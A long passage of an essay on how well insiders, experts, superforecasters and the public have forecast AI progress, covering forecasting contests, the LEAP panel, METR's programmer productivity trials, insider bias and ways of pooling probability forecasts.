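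The rules would have been less useful for some of the AI questions. The best score on MATH was about 7% until the middle of 2022, so a trend line drawn that May would have been almost flat. A single new model then raised the best score to 50%.

### Steinhardt's contest

Another group of forecasters had already underestimated that jump. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests, including MATH and MMLU, on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

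The forecasters expected scores on MATH of about 13% in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, because he had thought the problems would stay hard for machines for longer. In the summer of 2022, about a year after the forecasts, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the result of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

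Steinhardt then began publishing his own forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with other people's. For June 2023, he slightly overestimated the MATH result and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, but both fell well inside his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were within range on MATH but far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

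He made his own forecast for MATH by listing ways models might improve and guessing how much each would add. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data.

The 2022 tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt could not yet score it and instead compared its forecasts with Metaculus's latest. On that basis he ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. Scoring in 2025 confirmed that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters.

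Part of the experts' advantage may have come from keeping up with AI news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva came out at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it first. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but they remained below the experts' forecasts.

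Insiders can also know things they aren't free to use. A commenter on Steinhardt's post took part in both contests but declined to answer the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result, months before the public did. When the best-informed people in a tournament abstain for this reason, its results will understate what insiders know.

In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that experts underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. He thinks experts did better in the tournament partly because they had to write down numbers and were offered a small reward for being right, though the experts who volunteer may also be the better forecasters.

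### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 responded. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so the sample was self-selected. Nearly three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, but most of those had five years of experience or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

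In other words, they were mostly junior insiders who expected very fast progress.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
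| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were nearly exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They did much better than the 2022 tournament's forecasters, but their task was easier. They forecast one year ahead instead of two or three, and the survey gave them recent scores to start from. Those scores soon included results from OpenAI's new o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The respondents also expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Still, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so high expectations alone don't explain the result.

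Even this group forecast only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used numbers for OpenAI that were already months old, and the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

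They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was, partly because some thought AI would soon take jobs. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as doubters expect. The result on public concern fits this remark fairly well, but the result on revenue contradicts it. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found a different pattern, in which forecasters underestimated test scores but somewhat overestimated economic measures.

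Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons forecast, which was low because many respondents doubted that a model could give a beginner much help.

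### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to track how forecasters change their minds, which one-off contests can't show. LEAP asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. About 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public answer the same questions.

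"Expert" is again broader than "insider." LEAP (2025) counted 277 experts in its August and September 2025 round. Fewer than half, the 63 computer scientists and 57 people who worked in industry, were clearly insiders. The others were 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. A reader replied that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, each solving at most one. This makes the jump look smaller, but the forecast was still far too low.

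The panel's forecasts of task length failed almost as quickly. The testing group METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. These were the median forecasts, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

| Group | Record at the end of 2026 | Year the record reaches 8 hours |
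|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, while people were still answering, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two forecasts, with more than seven months left.

The experts' figure implies about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to more than six hours by the end of December. As in the 2022 tournament, both groups could have forecast better by extending the recent trend.

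The final scoring of the panel's forecasts may be less clear. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, used a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, so a result on them would not be strictly comparable with the forecasts. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks with checkable answers, but that models did worse where the work needed judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

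In these forecasts the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, whereas in 2022 the experts had expected faster progress. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters had also raised their rating of how important AI will be by 2040 by more, adding 0.39 points on a ten-point scale in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts.

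The panel's experts still expected more in some areas of practical use. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. He judged that it was doubling each year, which gives

$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\%$$

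for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He then asked himself what might prove him wrong, such as an accident that led to stricter rules, or Tesla suddenly turning its existing cars into taxis. The median expert said 7.3% for 2027. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city. The answer will show whether experts overestimate adoption in AI as they did in climate technology.

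One of the panel's most quoted findings went wrong because of its wording. The institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. titotal, a blogger on the EA Forum, explained why these are different questions. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to say so even if it doesn't. That person should answer

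$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%.$$

Nobody knows how many panelists noticed the difference, and at least one superforecaster admitted he hadn't. The institute corrected its report. It had chosen the odd wording because votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

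Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had been more hopeful. In January 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Press reports later suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

OpenAI published a proof in September 2026 that they can. Hassabis was about two months early, and apparently right about the problem but wrong about which company would solve it. His remark is hard to score because he said only "might," but it was much more accurate about the mathematics than a date in the 2030s would have been.

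It is tempting to conclude that an insider beat the whole panel. But the panel was answering a different question. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute recognized the solution, and its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For an answer of "yes" by the end of 2030, a solution therefore had to be in print by the end of 2028:

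$$P(\text{yes by 2030}) = P(\text{in print by 2028}) \times P(\text{recognized by 2030} \mid \text{in print by 2028}).$$

A forecaster who gave AI a 40% chance of producing the proof, and the Clay institute an even chance of recognizing it in time, would answer 20%. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture took about seven years to go from publication to recognition. If Navier–Stokes takes as long, the panel's 2030 question will resolve "no," and the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities will score best.

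Mayland had read the rules, and he gave 2% for 2027 because the two-year wait made that almost impossible, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast most. He had to decide whether the head of an AI company was exaggerating, and he called this part of a forecaster's job being "a bullshit filter." He was surprised that the others' forecasts were half his figure, and thought that some might have missed the remark while others had lowered their forecasts because of the rules.

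The Navier–Stokes proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but most experts leave it out, so some may say that the proof works only through a loophole. The Clay institute will have to decide whether the proof counts.

The other difficulty is deciding who deserves credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard rumors of his work with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and adopted their approach. OpenAI denies having seen the work. This dispute hardly matters for the panel's question, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI models too. It may matter more that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had devised the method, because AI's contribution counts as substantial help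 only if five specialists judge that it is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI."

Forecasts with simpler conditions were also too late. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked when AI, working independently, would settle one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the proof, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for solving an unsolved problem of this kind. That date did not depend on the Clay institute's rules, so it is better evidence than the panel's 20% that most insiders did not expect this so soon.

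### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. He suggests that when they predict something in "six months", it should be read as six to 18 months.

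Todd started with his own rough expectations for the end of 2026, which he had published in a March 2025 article arguing that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. He judges that about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and made formal forecasts, which he could compare with those of its experts, superforecasters and public. He had no such panel for company leaders, so he relied on their public statements.

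His clearest example is FrontierMath. He predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had forecast the same test much better months earlier, predicting 40% for the end of 2025.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. He predicted that task length would reach six hours by the end of 2026, about twice what most of the panel expected, and in October this seemed on track. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

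Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% may take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise should expect the same amount of progress to take a score from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

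A few people did expect faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Todd says that events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of those forecasters, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

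The 18 months Todd picked favor optimists because the faster trend continued during that period. Nobody could be sure in March 2025 that it would, and optimists might have looked badly wrong if it had slowed. Todd also had a stake in the answer, since critics had accused his article of repeating company hype.

He also graded the forecasts in October 2026, though many were for the end of that year. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, as the superforecasters' did on revenue, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true. Scott Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey had the same problem.

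Todd may be wrong to call his 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 "woefully off." If he was answering the panel's question, the two-year wait had already made a "yes" almost impossible, and 7% was probably too high.

The rule for company leaders needs the most caution, because he tested it on a short period that was unusually good for them. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule, at least at Anthropic, but Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis was years too early.

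## Whether working in the field distorts judgment

People who work in AI have predicted progress both too early and too late. Company leaders have usually set dates too early for their own products, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove top-level theorems decades later than it did. Overconfidence from building AI could explain only the early predictions, so an account of how working in the field affects judgment also has to explain the late ones.

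There are five common explanations for why insiders' forecasts might differ from outsiders'. Optimists may be more likely to join the field, and bold claims may bring insiders money and attention. Insiders may estimate timelines without checking how long similar projects took, or give too much weight to earlier predicted dates and to the difficulties of their own methods. They also see results before anyone else does, which should improve their forecasts.

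### Who joins the field

If AI research attracts people who are already hopeful about it, newcomers should be about as optimistic as veterans. If working in the field changes people's minds, the gap between insiders and outsiders should grow with years on the job. The 2016 survey found no clear difference by seniority, which fits the first explanation better.

But hope doesn't seem to draw people into AI research in general. In Walsh's survey, the non-experts expected human-level AI 26 years sooner than the AI researchers did. Selection probably matters more when researchers choose a specialty or an employer. Such selection would explain why people working on general AI predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, and why the staff of a leading AI company might predict even earlier ones.

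Insiders' enthusiasm also has limits. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate group of AI experts. The two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would be too weak.

People also leave the field, and a survey of last year's conference authors won't reach someone who gave up on AI three years earlier. To separate selection from the effects of the work, someone would have to ask students for their predicted dates before they chose a specialty and again ten years later. But the large surveys started with people who were already researchers.

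### Money and reputation

If money distorts what insiders say, they should be bolder in public than in private. The gap of perhaps a decade between published predictions and surveys fits this, but selective publication could also explain it.

A poll inside Anthropic is a better test. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They had no investors to impress in their answers, so Amodei's public optimism seems to match what the people around him believe. Money could still be a cause, because people whose pay depends on a company's success may sincerely come to believe that it will succeed.

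Concern for reputation can also push forecasts later. An executive raising money gains from predicting an early date, but an academic may look foolish for doing so, especially in a field where people remember Simon's overoptimistic forecasts. The incentive to promise too much can't explain why conference researchers expected progress in mathematics so much later than it came.

### Plans and past projects

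Seymour Fox told Kahneman's textbook team about the record of similar projects and rated the team as slightly below average. Nobody challenged his figures, but the team ignored them, quietly dropped the subject and carried on.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes such behavior to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. The same tendency makes people too cautious about risk, because they judge each gamble alone and overlook that good and bad luck partly cancel out over many gambles. An organization can make timid decisions and still believe schedules that are far too optimistic, so a laboratory's careful budget doesn't show that its dates are realistic.

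Psychologists call this optimism about one's own schedule the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published five studies of it. In the first, 37 students predicted when they would finish their theses. They expected to need 34 days on average and took about 55, longer even than the 49 days they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could. In a later study, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the current task. When other people predicted how long a student would take, they relied more on the student's past record and overestimated the time.

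So we should expect builders to set dates too early for their own projects and observers to set them too late. Driverless taxis fit this pattern, since Musk and Fields promised them too soon and Brooks expected them later than they arrived. The same pattern may also explain why surveyed researchers set some dates too late. A researcher asked when AI will write theorems or win at poker is usually forecasting someone else's project, as an observer would. But the same researchers were too hopeful about robots folding laundry. This explanation was also found after the results were in, so it needs testing on new forecasts.

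Construction planners take the outside view using a method called reference class forecasting. They collect finished projects of the same kind, see how far each overran, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. If half of comparable projects took at least 1.6 times as long as planned, a project planned for five years has an even chance of finishing within eight. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended the method in 2005, alongside traditional methods. It works better for forecasting AI products, such as a taxi service opening in another city, than for forecasting human-level AI, which has no finished examples to collect.

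### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Nobody can yet check a date for human-level AI, but anyone with a clock can check whether AI makes a two-hour task shorter. METR did this in the trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then assigned tasks at random, allowing AI tools on some and forbidding them on others. It measured

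$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1,$$

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. METR also described the study to economists and machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

| Who judged | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes two hours without AI |
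|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 39% shorter | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| The programmers, before | 24% shorter | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| The programmers, afterward | 20% shorter | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Measured | 19% longer | 2 hours 23 minutes |

None of the machine-learning experts forecast a slowdown. At least one economist did, but on average the two groups were too optimistic by almost the same amount. Working in AI apparently didn't make the experts more optimistic than the economists. The programmers, who knew the projects best, were less wrong than either group.

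They also had a fair idea of where AI would do better or worse, even though they misjudged its overall effect. On the third of tasks where they expected AI to help most, it did not slow them down. The researchers surveyed in 2016, by contrast, got the overall pace about right but were poor at predicting particular tasks.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Participants worked on code they knew extremely well, using the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) ran another trial from August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

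METR considers the new data unreliable because the keenest users of AI stayed away. More programmers refused to do half their work without it, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures suggest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial time saving, so their forecasts again contained some information.

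Part of the confusion comes from equating speed with value. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increases in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. AI can let a researcher build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days, but the chart may add little to the project. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

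METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers to be more realistic, as the students did when they had to use their past experience. They may also have overcorrected, since their organization is known for the slowdown result. They did save time on some tasks. METR (2026) estimated from the records of seven of its technical staff that an AI coding tool made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the work they used it for in January 2026, and it treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

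### Old numbers and familiar difficulties

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Although the number had nothing to do with the question, the median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

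AI researchers have heard "twenty years" throughout their careers, and the figure probably affects their forecasts. Published dates cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, which is consistent with anchoring, as are some survey answers in which the waiting times were nearly the same in 2022 as in 2016. The cluster alone is weak evidence, because a forecaster who isn't anchored can also keep giving the same wait. The survey answers about language tasks are stronger evidence, because AI had visibly improved at those tasks between the two surveys.

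Researchers may also anchor on the difficulties of their own methods. Someone who works on a program's failures every day knows many obstacles, and may not consider that another method could avoid most of them. This explanation fits Coulom's forecast for Go and LeCun's argument that small errors must ruin a long answer. It fits the early optimists less well. Simon worked on programs that had just begun to prove theorems, and he seems to have anchored on their success. Because anchoring can account for forecasts that are too high or too low, it is hard to test unless someone recorded the starting figure beforehand.

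### What insiders see first

Insiders with private information should do best on short-term questions about systems that already exist, and outsiders should move toward their view as the information comes out. Some people do have such information; one contestant declined to forecast a score because he already knew GPT-4's result. It is harder to tell how much of the difference in expectations comes from private information.

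In surveys in August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and the public mostly the same questions. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults from an online panel, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Both groups estimated when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of the Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

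The public could answer "don't know," and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left those answers out. Counting them as "no" would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, so the gap could be wider.

General enthusiasm should have raised the staff's opinion of today's AI too, and it apparently didn't. But people can test present abilities, so there is less room for wishful thinking in judging them than in forecasting 2030. The agreement about present abilities is also evidence against secret models being the main cause, at least if employees included unreleased models when they judged what AI could do now.

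Anthropic's staff and the public have very different experiences of AI at work. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the public. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public have much the same theory of the labor market but different experiences of AI.

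Anthropic's staff have some real evidence from their own experience. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they took up AI agents, and that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Employees could see this happening before the October report. But Anthropic is an unusual company, and its staff may expect the rest of the economy to change as easily. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings accounted for the largest part of this gap, and METR's trial had shown how unreliable people's own estimates of time savings can be.

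Slow updating could also cause errors among the public. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The rise is consistent with the public catching up, but a single change between two online samples is weak evidence.

How forecasters change their minds over time says more. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Suppose someone's probability will become $p_1$ with chance $q$ and $p_2$ otherwise. Today's probability should be the average of the two:

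$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_2.$$

If Ruth gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2030, but thinks she is equally likely to say 30% or 50% next year, she should say 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is updating too slowly.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In late 2025 it published a new model with later dates than its previous one. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. The milestone was when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. Another update that year moved the dates only slightly earlier.

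The large change came in November 2026, when every author in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Before that, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

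Simple enthusiasm doesn't explain these revisions well, because an enthusiast has no reason to push a date back before it comes due. Musk, by contrast, moved his dates later only as his deadlines approached or passed. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, which could mean that it was updating too slowly, but this is weak evidence because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

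The November change was based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. People inside that laboratory could have noticed the speedup first, so outsiders may have been learning what insiders already knew, or everyone may have been overreacting to the same news. What happens by the 2027 date will help to decide between these explanations.

### Tetlock's study of experts

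The best general evidence on whether knowing a subject helps people forecast it comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. Most questions, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, had three possible answers.

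The experts' forecasts were little better than assigning every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields were. Both groups beat undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so some knowledge helped, but knowing more than a well-informed newspaper reader seemed to make little difference.

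How people reasoned mattered more. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs," for people who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes," for people who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst at long-range forecasts in their own specialties, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more ways to defend the big idea. Experts whom the media often consulted also tended to be less accurate.

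Only some of Tetlock's findings carry over to technology. Simple trend rules, which did well in his research, also beat the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament. His result about specialists carries over less well. In that tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI tests, though experts did worse on climate technology. Test scores often improve steadily, and a specialist may know about a new method or an unfinished model that will raise them. Elections and wars have fewer such trends, although officials with secret information may have a similar advantage there.

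Tetlock used a questionnaire to identify hedgehogs and foxes. The AI tournaments mostly compared people by occupation or past accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether his result on thinking style holds for AI. Labeling Kurzweil a hedgehog and Shannon a fox now would not be good evidence either, because anyone who does so already knows who was right.

### What distorts outsiders

Outsiders often learn about AI late and at second hand. For example, the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says METR's original slowdown finding was "all over the place," but its author had only just come across the February update. Overly optimistic errors spread too. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that treated the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost.

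Outdated knowledge does little harm in a field that is barely changing, but when AI improves quickly, it leads people to underestimate future progress. Superforecasters made this error about mathematics in 2022. Outdated knowledge should also be the easiest problem to fix, because people outside the field can avoid judging AI by a two-year-old program if they try the latest systems every few months.

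Arguments from principle, such as Taube's from Gödel's theorem, are harder to correct. Someone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible has no reason to change that view as programs gradually improve, because each new program still falls short of it. The view looks right for years and then suddenly proves wrong. Insiders argue this way too, as Bar-Hillel did about translation and LeCun about tables, but outsiders may do it more because they have fewer results of their own to reason from. Even a sound argument about what a method lacks is no basis for predicting when someone will find another method.

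Some outside skeptics also have an audience that rewards doubt. A writer whose subscribers pay to read that AI is a bubble has a reason to keep saying so, just as the head of an AI company has a reason to keep promising progress. Zitron has a large audience and a poor record, but we can't tell from one case whether his audience caused the errors. Tetlock's finding about media attention is broader evidence, but it is an equally good reason to distrust famous optimists. Caplan conceded quickly, but he writes mostly about economics, so he had much less to lose by admitting a mistake about AI than a writer whose readers come for the doubt.

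## How much weight to give each source

A person can combine an insider's and an outsider's forecasts of the same event instead of choosing between them. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts. But the best way to combine forecasts depends on where they came from.

### Two kinds of average

The simple average adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

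$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

For the olympiad gold medal, the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% average 5.45%.

The other common method averages log-odds. It converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, takes the logarithm, averages the results and converts the average back:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This gives 4.5% for the gold medal, which is not much different. The methods differ more when one forecaster is nearly certain. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance that the Clay institute will recognize an AI proof within a year, and another, who has read the rules, gives 1%. The simple average is 10.5% and the log-odds average is 4.8%. If the second person says 0.01% instead, the simple average falls only to 10.0%, but the log-odds average falls to 0.5%.

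*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log-odds method because it gives serious weight to experts' low probabilities. This helps only if the low figure comes from knowledge rather than stubbornness. If one person gives human-level AI a probability of zero, as Taube's argument implies, the combined figure is zero whatever everyone else thinks.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method of combining forecasts is correct. The simple average is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, one forecast might apply if language models keep improving and the other if they stall. The log-odds average is right when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence. Multiplying their odds is right when each has independent evidence and they all started from even odds. For forecasts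 of 30% and 80%, the three methods give 55%, 57% and 63%.

Multiplying forecasters' odds can produce a probability higher than any of their individual forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes the reasoning behind this: if all the forecasters say 60% and each used different information, someone who knew that could be much more confident. With five such forecasters, the combined odds are $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, or a probability of 88%. But people who forecast AI mostly read the same test results, so five insiders who say 60% may provide little more evidence than one.

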